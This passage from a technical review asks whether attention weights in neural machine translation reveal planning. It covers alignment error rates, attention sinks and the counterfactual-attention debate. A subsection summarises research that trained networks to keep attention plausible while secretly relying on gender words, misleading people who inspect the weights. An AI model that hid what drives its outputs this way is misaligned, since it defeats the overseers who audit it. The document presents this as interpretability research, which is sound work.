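The first bracket's alignment has moved from the verb to the question mark. Aharoni and Goldberg say that the bracket attends to main verbs or structural markers, so both rows would count as successes. With a shift to the left, a decoder that favoured the question mark would seem to favour the verb. This can't be rare, because German puts many verbs at the end of a clause, beside a comma, full stop or question mark. The difference matters for the planning interpretation because "gekauft" gives the decoder an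 event to write about later, while the question mark mainly indicates what kind of clause to open.

A decoder whose attention is shifted may not lose much information. The encoder's left-to-right network reads "gekauft" just before the question mark, so the source vector at the question mark probably contains a good deal about the verb. This may be why a system with such odd attention links can translate well.

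### A bracket has no translation

An annotator who knows German can link "buy" to "gekauft", and the system's link can be checked against that. No one can make such a link for (S, because it translates no German word. Neither the annotators of the 508 sentences nor fast-align had any brackets to link. Li notes that people can't supply correct soft weights for any word, because they have no way to decide whether it deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

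The existing ways of handling words that aren't aligned to any source word don't help with brackets. Koehn and Knowles ignored such words, which would drop every bracket from the score. Ghader and Monz treated them as if they were aligned equally to every source word. By that standard, a bracket's attention would score best if it were spread evenly over the sentence, and attention concentrated on the verb would count as an error.

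In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) give an example of what happens when a method must link an output word that has no counterpart in the source. They blanked out one source word at a time and linked each output word to the source word whose removal lowered its probability most. For "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", translated from Chinese, this linked "a" to the Chinese for "navigator", although the Chinese sentence has no article. When they also blanked out earlier English words, removing "is" lowered the probability of "a" more than removing any Chinese word did, and they concluded that "a" should have no source link.

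Many brackets, such as a closing )NP, are probably like "a" in this respect. The first bracket whose label varies is different because only (ROOT comes before it, so its label must depend on the German. But the label could depend on several German words together, and taking the highest weight would still select only one.

One could build an answer key from syntax by parsing the German and linking each English clause bracket to the verb of the matching German clause. This would be a useful test of whether brackets follow clause structure. It would not show that the verb is the correct link, because the key's designer would have assumed that from the start.

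### What later work found in Transformers

Because a Transformer has many rows of weights for each output token, Li and colleagues summed the heads in each layer of a six-layer German-English model and scored each layer separately. The fourth layer did best, with an AER of 0.540. Linking words that often occur together in the training data, without a neural network, did slightly better, at 0.530. A model with only one layer did better than both, at 0.486.

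*Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) reports more success with the fifth of six layers, which had an alignment error rate of 0.326. The third layer's rate was 0.945, so nearly all its links were wrong. The next-to-last layer, which did best in this small model, had an error rate of 0.668 in a larger one.

Garg and colleagues then trained one head of the larger model to reproduce GIZA++'s links. The AER fell to 0.175, and the BLEU score stayed at 33.1. A model can evidently translate equally well whether or not its attention gives readable links. In the English-German version, the links were best in the fifth pass through the training data and then got worse.

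Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, attributed much of the problem to the decoder computing its attention weights before it chooses the next word. If two possible translations diverge at some step, one with a noun and the other with a verb, the weights at that step are the same for both, though the correct links differ. Chen and colleagues therefore read each word's link one step later, when the word is the decoder's input. This change, together with reading the weights from a lower layer, reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from 0.333 to 0.209, close to GIZA++'s 0.188.

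They also trained probes, small models that predict a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. In every layer, the best probes were more than 98% accurate at identifying the word the decoder had just taken in. For the word it was about to write, accuracy was 83.5% in the best layer. At a given step, the vectors that determine the attention weights contain more reliable information about the previous word than about the next one.

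The same thing may have happened in the shifted recurrent systems, although Chen and colleagues tested only Transformers. In Nematus, the intermediate state that sets the weights has just taken in the previous token, so it might well favour that token's source word. The baseline links "ging" to "one", which fits this, because the decoder wrote "one" immediately after "went".

A lag of this kind would affect later brackets more than the first, so it is mostly not a problem for the claim about the first bracket. In (VP had (NP a cat )NP, the bracket (NP comes right after "had". With a lag of one step, its row would peak at "hatte" because the decoder had just written the English verb. Aharoni and Goldberg report in their slides that opening brackets in general attend to main verbs. A lag could produce some of that pattern, but not at the first bracket, (ROOT, or the second, because no word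 comes before either.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that 60.6% of the alignment errors in their best layer linked a word to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. The vectors that the decoder reads from these positions were often close to zero. The positions therefore serve as attention sinks, where a high weight lets the decoder take in very little from the source and rely on what it has already written, as when it writes "gentlemen" after "ladies and".

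The position that serves this purpose can change between training runs. In four of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's five runs it was the end marker, and in the fifth it was the full stop. Prepositions and similar words had more than half their attention on one of these final tokens 49.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% for verbs. If a bracket's highest weight is on a closing punctuation mark, the size of that weight alone doesn't show whether the decoder read anything useful there. This doubt applies less to a high weight on a mid-sentence verb, at least in the models Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested.

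All four groups evaluated their alignment links on the same German-English dataset as Ghader and Monz, so the figures are roughly comparable. Each group took the source word with the highest attention weight as the aligned word.

| Study | Weights used | AER |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fourth layer, as the decoder writes the word | 0.540 |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Best layer, as the decoder writes the word | 0.477 |
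| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | As above, ignoring the final tokens | 0.393 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fifth layer, as the decoder writes the word | 0.333 |
| Garg and colleagues | Fifth layer, as the decoder writes the word | 0.326 |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Best layer, one step later | 0.298 |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | As above, ignoring the final tokens | 0.235 |
| Chen and colleagues | Third layer, one step later | 0.209 |

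Accuracy varies widely, even though these are all Transformers doing the same task. With a good choice of layer and step, the links are almost as accurate as a statistical aligner's, but finding that choice depends on comparing the links with known word links, or with those from a model trained in the opposite direction. Neither comparison can guide the choice for a bracket.

Forced decoding may also make attention look somewhat worse than it is. Aharoni and Goldberg examined the decoder's own translations, whereas these tests fed it someone else's. Li and colleagues had people align 200 of their Chinese-English system's own translations. Blanking out source words gave an AER of 0.204 on those, against 0.418 on human translations. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because the correct links differ, and fast-align also did better on the system's own output. The gap is still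 large enough to suggest that a decoder's links are clearer when it produces its own translations.

### Links in current models

Recent work on models with a separate encoder still finds attention to be a partial guide. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared attention weights with other estimates of how much each part of a recording affects the output, and found that attention captured about half of what those estimates identified. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) took attention patterns from one translation model and added them to another. They helped little and often did harm in the cross-attention, but helped a good deal in the encoder.

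Many translation systems are now decoder-only language models, with no encoder or cross-attention. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the heads that matter most for translation by where they attend. Some concentrate on source words, some attend to language names and structural cues such as colons, and others spread their attention evenly over the context. If such a model wrote a bracket, one head could attend to a verb while another attended to a colon.

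Some of these heads give usable word links. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) used the language model Gemma 4 to translate speech while the speaker was still talking. They had another model align words in sample translations, scored every head by how often its highest weight fell on the aligned word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. As Gemma drafts a translation, the system checks which source word these heads attend to most for each new token, and stops if the speaker hasn't reached that word yet. For English-German at low delay, the system scored 28.76 BLEU, against 22.35 for the organisers' baseline.

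Their system doesn't need exact links. It smooths the weights over seven neighbouring source tokens before picking the highest, and allows a margin of one token, so an error of one position would seldom matter. Even in the selected heads, an average of only 17% of the attention went to the source text and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, so the highest source weight is only the largest part of a fairly small share.

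The model that supplies the reference links can also make mistakes when a token has no counterpart. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an aligner and had a person check 50 of its English-Chinese results. One kind of mistake was to link text to the source passage when the text translated nothing in it. An aligner that makes this mistake would probably link (S to a German word if asked to align it.

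*Translation Heads* (2026) reports that the heads that matter for translating a whole sentence can be identified just from how the model predicts the first word. Some of those heads mainly determine which language the model writes in, and others transfer the meaning of the source sentence. Attention at the first token can therefore be related to starting the translation in general as well as to a particular word.

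Repeating the 2017 observation in a decoder-only model would require choosing which heads to read at the first bracket. Fuxa and Macháček's method would select the heads that best track words, but those heads may have no useful role when the model writes a bracket. Choosing the heads that attend to verbs would build the expected result into the test.

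## What besides planning could draw the first bracket to a verb or a question mark?

Even if the alignment is right and the first opening bracket puts its highest weight on the German verb or question mark, the decoder might not be preparing any later words. It might be choosing a clause label, or it might need nothing from the source but still have to put the weight somewhere. The pattern might also be a side effect of what the network learned at other steps. And high weight on the verb might not mean that the decoder is using information about the verb itself, because the vector at that position also contains information about the words around it.

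Researchers have measured most of these effects in other networks but not in Aharoni and Goldberg's, so the case for each rests partly on reasoning from the architecture.

### Choosing a clause label

The bracket after (ROOT names the type of the whole sentence, using labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists parsed by hand. These are the labels a parser would typically give:

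| German | Start of the English tree | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Jane hatte eine Katze. | (ROOT (S (NP Jane | Statement |
| Hatte Jane eine Katze? | (ROOT (SQ Did (NP Jane | Yes-or-no question |
| Wo ist die Katze? | (ROOT (SBARQ (WHADVP Where | Question with a question word |
| Heute nicht. | (ROOT (FRAG Not (NP today | Fragment |

The first two German sentences contain the same words. Only the position of the verb and the final punctuation show whether the label should be (S or (SQ, and neither clue is enough alone. German commands also start with the verb, and "Jane hatte eine Katze?" is a question with the word order of a statement, so a parser would probably still label it (S. A missing verb also suggests a fragment or a bare noun phrase. In the "Hopfen und Malz" headline, the hyphen may be the best clue.

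To choose a label, the decoder looks ahead by one token at most. The label is the current token if the decoder is writing (S, and the next token if it is writing (ROOT. The label constrains later words. For example, the word after (SQ is usually an auxiliary such as "did". But the decoder passes that information on by writing the label, which becomes its input at the next step. Planning in a more interesting sense would require the decoder's state to carry something that the label doesn't, such as the fact that the verb will be "had".

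There is good evidence that attention can learn to find verbs for grammatical purposes. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words in English text. One of its heads links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word at the best fixed distance. BERT learned this without any syntax labels. Aharoni and Goldberg's decoder loses accuracy whenever it writes the wrong label, so its training more directly rewards finding the words that determine the label. It is still an inference that the decoder finds those words at the first bracket.

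One of the printed examples fits this explanation poorly. In "Die Ukraine hatte gewarnt, Russland könnte auch die Gasversorgung für Europa unterbrechen" ("Ukraine had warned that Russia could also stop the supply of gas to Europe"), Aharoni and Goldberg underline "unterbrechen" ("stop"). This infinitive in the embedded clause gives little information about the type of the whole sentence. "Hatte", in second position, would give much more. The example is also hard to explain as planning, because the English verb "stop" comes late in the translation, after "had warned".

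If label choice explains the pattern, attention should change with the kind of label. For (SBAR, which opens a subordinate clause, the best clue is often a conjunction such as "dass" ("that"). For (PP, which opens a prepositional phrase, it is usually the German preposition. The main verb would seldom help the decoder choose between (NP and (PP. The conference slides suggest that opening brackets of every kind attend to the main verb, and if they do, label choice can't be the full explanation.

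### What if the first bracket is (ROOT?

If the bracket that Aharoni and Goldberg inspected was (ROOT, the decoder had no label to choose at that step. It only had to detect the first step, which it could do because there was no previous token.

What could training teach the attention mechanism at such a step? Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which adds up −log(p) over all the output tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Call the loss on (ROOT L₁ and the loss on everything after it L₂₊. The equations for the attention weights and the context vector then give the effect of changing the first-step score at source position *i*:

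∂L/∂eᵢ₁ = αᵢ₁ (hᵢ − c₁) · g

g = ∂L₁/∂c₁ + ∂L₂₊/∂c₁

The terms with ∂ are rates of change, and g describes how the loss responds to small changes in the context vector c₁. So training raises the verb's score if moving c₁ towards the verb's source vector would reduce the loss.

The first part of g comes from (ROOT itself and shrinks along with 1 − p. Every training tree starts with (ROOT, so p soon gets very close to 1 and this part almost disappears. The rest comes from later tokens, which c₁ can affect only through the decoder's state. So if training specifically taught the decoder to attend to the verb at (ROOT, that was because attending to it helped with later output.

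That favours planning, but perhaps not by much. The clause label is one step away, while "had", in the sentence about Jane's cat, is six steps away, and the signal can weaken at each update of the state. The decoder may therefore be reading the verb at (ROOT to help it choose between (S and (SQ. It could wait and read the verb when it writes the label, but reading one clue during the spare step at (ROOT lets it read another at the next step.

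Another possibility is that the decoder learned nothing specific to the first step. The network uses the same matrices to calculate attention scores at every step. The average tree has about 50 tokens, so the first step is only about a fiftieth of the steps that shape those matrices.

The scoring formula also allows a kind of default. For small inputs, tanh(x) is close to x, so the score is approximately:

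eᵢⱼ ≈ vₐᵀUₐs′ⱼ + vₐᵀWₐhᵢ

The first term adds the same amount to every source position's score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The weights would then depend only on the second term, which ranks the source vectors the same way whatever the decoder is doing. A trained decoder can't work like this throughout, because its attention has to move around the sentence. But where training does little to change the weights, they may stay close to this default ranking. Verbs could easily come near the top, since their form and position matter for many other output tokens.

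If the bracket was (S instead, the first part of g doesn't disappear, and the decoder can learn in training to find the verb simply because that helps with the label.

All of this follows from the equations, but the paper reports nothing that would confirm it or rule it out. A default ranking would probably also show up at other steps that need little from the source, such as )NP and )ROOT, and it might change between training runs. The first bracket "consistently" attends to certain words, but a default ranking could produce that consistency too.

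### When attention has nothing to fetch

The decoder's attention weights must sum to 1 even when it needs nothing from the source. In many networks, the unneeded weight goes to punctuation or boundary tokens, which are similar to the question marks and hyphens in the 2017 study.

BERT takes in two passages at a time, with a separator token after each. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT's 12 goes to these separators. If attention were spread evenly, two tokens in an input of 128 would get about 1/64 of it. In the deepest layers, many heads attend to full stops and commas instead.

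Clark and colleagues doubt that the separators collect a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. The separators direct more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, so they can't be collecting much from the rest of the passage. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator, which suggests that the head has no function for those words. Clark and colleagues also calculated that, from the fifth layer on, small changes in attention to separators would hardly affect BERT's output.

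Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made a more direct test. A Transformer head transforms each input vector before adding it to the weighted sum. The contribution of position *i* therefore depends on the length, or norm, of the transformed vector f(xᵢ) as well as on the weight:

contribution of position *i* = αᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖

An attention weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. In BERT, separators, full stops and commas have high weights but mostly short vectors, so they contribute little. The end-of-sentence marker in a German-English Transformer showed the same pattern. When Kobayashi and colleagues linked each English word to the source position with the largest contribution rather than the highest weight, the best layer's alignment error rate fell from 0.477 to 0.414.

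A model can depend on attending to a position that supplies almost no information. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran the language model Llama-2-13B on a long book, letting it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The first tokens had been absorbing spare attention weight, and without them that weight went to other tokens and distorted the average. If blocking the first bracket's attention to a question mark ruined a translation, the cause might likewise be displaced weight, not lost information.

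Two papers also give direct evidence that these sinks come from the requirement that weights sum to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models using a sigmoid function without this requirement developed no sinks at sizes up to a billion parameters. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) keeps the requirement but gives a small language model a built-in place for spare weight. The first token then received 0.5% of the attention, compared with 6.0% in the ordinary model, and the vector that attention read at that token was 0.99 times the usual length, compared with 0.42 times.

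But high attention to a token with little meaning can affect the result. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two uses for sinks within the same network, in Transformers that process images. Some sinks had vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero made little difference. Others had vectors of normal length and sent the same information to many positions, so removing their contribution changed the result. The two kinds look alike in a grid of weights, so a question mark that gets high attention from the first bracket could be an idle sink or a source of information about the whole sentence.

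### Sinks and gates in translation

The largest attention sinks in translation are in Meta's 200-language translation model. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, had it translate 1,000 English sentences into four African languages. Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence marker, received 78% to 87% of the attention to the source. Ordinary words received 9% to 17%, and punctuation about 3%. These figures are averages over all layers, heads and steps, and they don't measure how much information the decoder read at each position.

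*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that the more weight a translation model put on the end marker, the more it relied on the decoder's own record of the translation so far. The correlation was high in almost every layer. Punctuation can have the same role as the end marker. *Mask-Align* (2020), a study of word alignment, describes the final punctuation mark as a collector of spare weight. Ignoring that mark reduced the error rate of ordinary attention by 7.7 points, but didn't help a version designed to let spare weight leak away.

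A translation system can also learn when not to attend to the source. In *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation*, Li and Zhu (2017) worked with a recurrent Chinese-English system much like the one in the bracket study. In 900 hand-aligned sentence pairs, 25.3% of the English words had no Chinese counterpart. Li and Zhu therefore added a sentinel, a vector computed from the decoder's memory that can receive attention weight in place of the source words. BLEU rose from 35.4 to 36.2, though the new system also had 10 million more parameters.

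The sentinel took at least 0.9 of the weight mostly for words like "the", "to" and "a", but also for "states", which usually followed "united". A (ROOT that starts every output is even easier to predict than "states" after "united", so a decoder with a sentinel would probably use the sentinel there.

The decoder might be planning even if it takes almost nothing from the source to write `(ROOT`. In Li and Zhu's equations, the sentinel affects only the choice of the current token, and the ordinary context vector still enters the decoder's state, so the decoder could still store information about the verb for later.

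Sinks don't explain the 2017 examples very well if the spare weight has a regular destination. The sinks that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in German-English Transformers were the final punctuation mark and the end marker. But the first bracket attended to "habe" and "investierte", which are near the start of sentences that end in full stops. In the headline about hops and malt, it attended to the hyphen and not to the full stop at the end. An alignment error of one position could make attention to a full stop look like attention to a final verb such as "unterbrechen", but it couldn't produce these other cases. A preference for verbs in statements and question marks in questions fits label choice better than it fits sinks.

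### Would a recurrent decoder need a sink?

Most of the evidence about sinks comes from Transformers, and one popular explanation for them doesn't apply to the 2017 decoder. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop a deep network from mixing its tokens together too much. Each attention layer blends the vectors further, and after many layers they can become hard to tell apart. In a typical prompt for Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker at the start, which limits the blending. The decoder in Nematus doesn't have this problem, because it reads the source vectors once per output token and doesn't pass them through a stack of attention layers.

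The explanation based on weights that sum to 1 also applies to Nematus, but Nematus has other ways to avoid reading the source. A Transformer head computes scores from keys and adds up separate value vectors, so a token can easily get a high score but contribute almost nothing. In Nematus, the same source vector hᵢ is used for both scoring and reading. Because different matrices process it for each, a token could still get a high weight and contribute little, but several matrices would all have to suppress the same vector. It may be easier for the second gated unit to keep the old state and take in little of the context vector.

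Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in models with gated attention, which would suggest that a decoder with such a gate doesn't need them. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports more mixed results. One of its gated models still put 7.1% of its attention on the first token, whose vector stayed at full length, and the gate blocked the information afterwards. If Nematus works this way, the vector at a question mark could be long and have a high weight, yet add almost nothing to the decoder's state. Multiplying weight by length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would then overestimate the question mark's contribution unless the calculation also included the gate.

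Another reason for caution is that sinks must arise in more than one way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in one family of models to a particular set of components, but other models have sinks without one or another of these components. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists sinks away from the first position among the things that the "do nothing" explanation has yet to account for. A sink on a German question mark or hyphen would be one of these.

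The closest measurements are from recurrent encoders that classify text or answer questions. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that punctuation received far more attention than its share of the tokens:

| Dataset | Share of tokens | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 11.0% | 28.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5% | 34.0% |
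| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% |

Recurrent networks can evidently favour punctuation too. But these networks don't generate text, and Mohankumar and colleagues suggest a different reason for the pattern, which is that the vector at a punctuation mark may summarise everything around it.

### Reading more than the verb

In a recurrent encoder, the vector at a word also reflects the rest of the sentence. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely the vectors in a text align with their average, on a scale where 1 means they all point in the same direction. The figure was 0.69 for film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. When they trained the network to keep its vectors more distinct, accuracy on the reviews fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%, and attention to punctuation largely disappeared across their tasks. This suggests that much of that attention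 arose because the vectors mixed information from different words, rather than because there was nothing useful to attend to.

Translation systems rely on such mixing. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied German nouns with more than one meaning, such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue. In their recurrent system, the average attention weight on an ambiguous noun was 0.63, about the same as the 0.62 for nouns in general and higher than the 0.48 for all words. They had expected attention to spread to the surrounding words, because a translator needs those words to choose between the meanings. The system still chose a correct translation 76% of the time. They concluded that the encoder had already put the necessary context into the noun's own vector.

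That was an inference from the weights, but *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) later tested the vectors themselves by training a probe to judge from a noun's vector whether a proposed translation had the right meaning. The vectors held a lot of relevant context, in recurrent encoders as well as Transformers, and even in the first layer.

The same must be true of verbs to some extent. When the first bracket attends to "hatte", the decoder may be getting information that the subject is singular, that the clause is a statement or that an object follows. It could also attend to a final question mark for information about the verb, or to the verb for evidence that the sentence is a question.

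There is a limit to how much this mixing can explain. Write each source vector as hᵢ = m + dᵢ, where m is the average of all the source vectors and dᵢ is what is distinctive about position *i*. Since the weights sum to 1, the context vector is:

cⱼ = m + Σᵢ αᵢⱼdᵢ

The decoder gets m wherever it attends, and its starting state is a transformed version of m. So at the first step, attending to the verb rather than another word can change only the distinctive part of what the decoder receives. That part probably contains the verb itself, its neighbours and its place in the clause, and the decoder could be using any of these.

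In the Achenbach sentence, the first bracket attended to "habe". The encoder's right-to-left network reads seven words between "angekauft" and "habe". The decoder could prepare to write "bought" from the position of "habe" only if enough information about buying remains after those steps, and the attention weights could be the same whether or not it does.

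## If the attention weights are changed, does the output change?

When the first bracket puts most of its attention weight on "habe", the weight alone doesn't show whether the decoder uses information from that word. A more direct test is to change the weights and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same when the attention is on a quite different word, it is hard to attribute that output to the original weights. Researchers call the altered weights counterfactual attention, and in 2019 they began a long argument about what such experiments prove, mostly for networks that classify text. One study applied the test to a German-English translation model, but its design left out the later tokens, which are the ones that matter for planning.

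### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions about a passage and judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network scored a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" at 0.01 (strongly negative). The word "waste" had a high attention weight, which made it a natural word to credit for the score. Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that emphasised "was" instead, and with the rest of the network unchanged, the score was still 0.01.

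They shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction, which was 0.006 for the film review. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as two distributions can be. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

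Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On long film reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately. They suspect the recurrent encoder lowers the correlation because it mixes information from different words.

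Sometimes two sets of weights give the same prediction for a purely mathematical reason. Weights α and α′ produce the same context vector whenever

Σᵢ (αᵢ − α′ᵢ) hᵢ = 0

and nothing after the attention step can then tell them apart. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a way to strip out the part of the weights that cancels like this, which leaves a single distribution for each context vector. Exact cancellation is easy in a medical record of 2,000 words if each vector has a few hundred numbers, since there are far more weights to adjust than numbers to match. A German sentence of 20 words will usually have no such alternatives. If a translator writes the same word after a change to its weights, it has almost certainly received a different context vector and chosen the same word anyway.

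Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In their main models, which attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised them because the models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

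Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the decision changed. This often took fewer removals than a random order. But ranking the weights by how sensitive the decision was to each one usually took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the sensitivity ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The researchers conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

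Decisions changed much sooner in models whose encoders looked only at neighbouring words and in models with no encoder. A recurrent encoder evidently spreads the useful information over many positions, so removing one of them has little effect. Serrano and Smith connect this with the off-by-one alignments that Koehn and Knowles found in machine translation.

They also warn against applying their test directly to translation. A classifier with five or ten possible answers seldom changes its decision for a trivial reason, but a translation model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and almost any change might alter its choice. By the same reasoning, a translated word that stays the same after a large change in the weights is rather informative.

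### What counts as an explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to Jain and Wallace's experiments. One was that no network had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text and inserted them into a network trained to work with its own. The other was that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings produce the same output.

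They therefore tried to train a whole network whose attention differed from the original's on every text. For each text, its training loss was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where *a* is the new network and *b* the original. The first term measures the gap between their predictions ŷ and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. Training makes the first small and the second large, and λ sets the balance between them.

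This partly worked. One such network classified film reviews as well as the original did, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace, who searched separately for each text, had found much larger differences for the same change in prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call that result "a considerable exaggeration" of how easily attention can be manipulated.

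They also tested whether the alternative weights were useful. They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and trained it to classify the same reviews. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to make them different from the originals. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered that the alternatives had lost.

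Two other checks by Wiegreffe and Pinter are relevant to the 2017 study. On two news datasets, a network with equal weights did almost exactly as well as one with trained attention, and changing the weights can't hurt performance much in a task that doesn't need them. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points. Its attention hardly varied between runs on short film reviews, but varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes. Aharoni and Goldberg may have looked at only one training run for the first bracket, and a pattern from a single run could be either stable or likely to change with another starting point.

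Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Yoav Goldberg, who also worked on the opening-bracket study, and Alon Jacovi warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that confusing the two is dangerous. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the existence of alternative weights doesn't undermine attention as a plausible explanation, but they accept that it should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation.

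Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured something close to both properties on the same texts. Annotators judged the three most-attended words relevant to the network's prediction in 84% of film reviews. Shuffling the weights lowered the network's accuracy only from 91% to 84%, so the predictions barely depended on the original weights even though those weights were highly plausible. In a question-answering task the weights were also plausible, but shuffling them cut accuracy from 98% to 24%.

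The 2017 bracket pattern resembles what a human translator might do, but that resemblance is no evidence that the decoder works the same way. A translator starting on a German sentence might well look for the verb first, especially if it comes at the end, which makes planning an attractive explanation for the pattern.

### Hiding what a network uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately produced attention that was plausible and unfaithful. They chose a set of words that the network was not supposed to attend to, and added a penalty to its training:

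penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They arranged the data so that gender was a useful clue, and penalised attention to gender words such as "she" and "Mr." With a recurrent encoder, the penalty reduced attention to those words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised network must still have been using them. People who looked at its attention weights tended to believe that it was not using gender words.

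The recurrent encoder made this easy because it copied information about gender into the vectors of neighbouring words, which the network could attend to instead. Other networks made the vectors of the forbidden words longer, so that a tiny weight was enough for those words to affect the output. Pruthi and colleagues report that attention was also easy to manipulate in tasks where the network generates a sequence, including English-German translation.

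Nobody trained the 2017 decoder to hide anything, so this result shows what can happen, not what usually happens. But it does mean low weights are no safer to interpret than high ones. If a later bracket put little weight on the German verb, the decoder might still be getting information about the verb from the word next to it.

### Why translation is different

Vashishth and colleagues argue that the early experiments were misleading because most of them used classifiers. A text classifier normally scores the words of every text against the same trained vector. Attention then acts as a fixed filter that favours some kinds of word, and the rest of the network can often work without it. In a translation model, the scores also depend on the decoder's state. The decoder needs different information at each step, and attention is its main way of getting it.

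Their experiments support this. They changed the attention weights at every step in a recurrent translator that had scored 31.3 BLEU on English-German image captions. Making the weights equal lowered the score by 29.4 points, and shuffling them lowered it by 29.7, which left hardly any correct translation. The same changes lowered the accuracy of text classifiers by an average of about 4 points.

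A translator trained with equal attention weights from the start lost only 10.4 points. So most of the collapse happened because the first system had learned to depend on its attention, not because translation is impossible without it. This dependence is what matters when interpreting a decoder that has already been trained.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method failed to produce different attention weights when extended from classification to question answering and judging pairs of sentences. There may be fewer alternative weights when attention depends on a second text, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

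Given these results, a translation model's output probably depends on its attention weights. But an experiment that changes the weights at every step at once doesn't show which steps mattered. A decoder could depend heavily on attention when it writes nouns and hardly at all when it writes brackets.

### One token at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a recurrent German-English translator of roughly the same kind as the 2017 system, except that it wrote plain English. The translator produced 139,465 tokens on a test set. For each one, they changed the attention weights at that step and checked whether the decoder still chose the same token.

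When translating one German sentence, the decoder produced "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar" ("accessible"). Moradi and colleagues removed all the weight from "verfügbar" and gave the largest weight to "alle" ("everyone"), but the decoder still produced "accessible".

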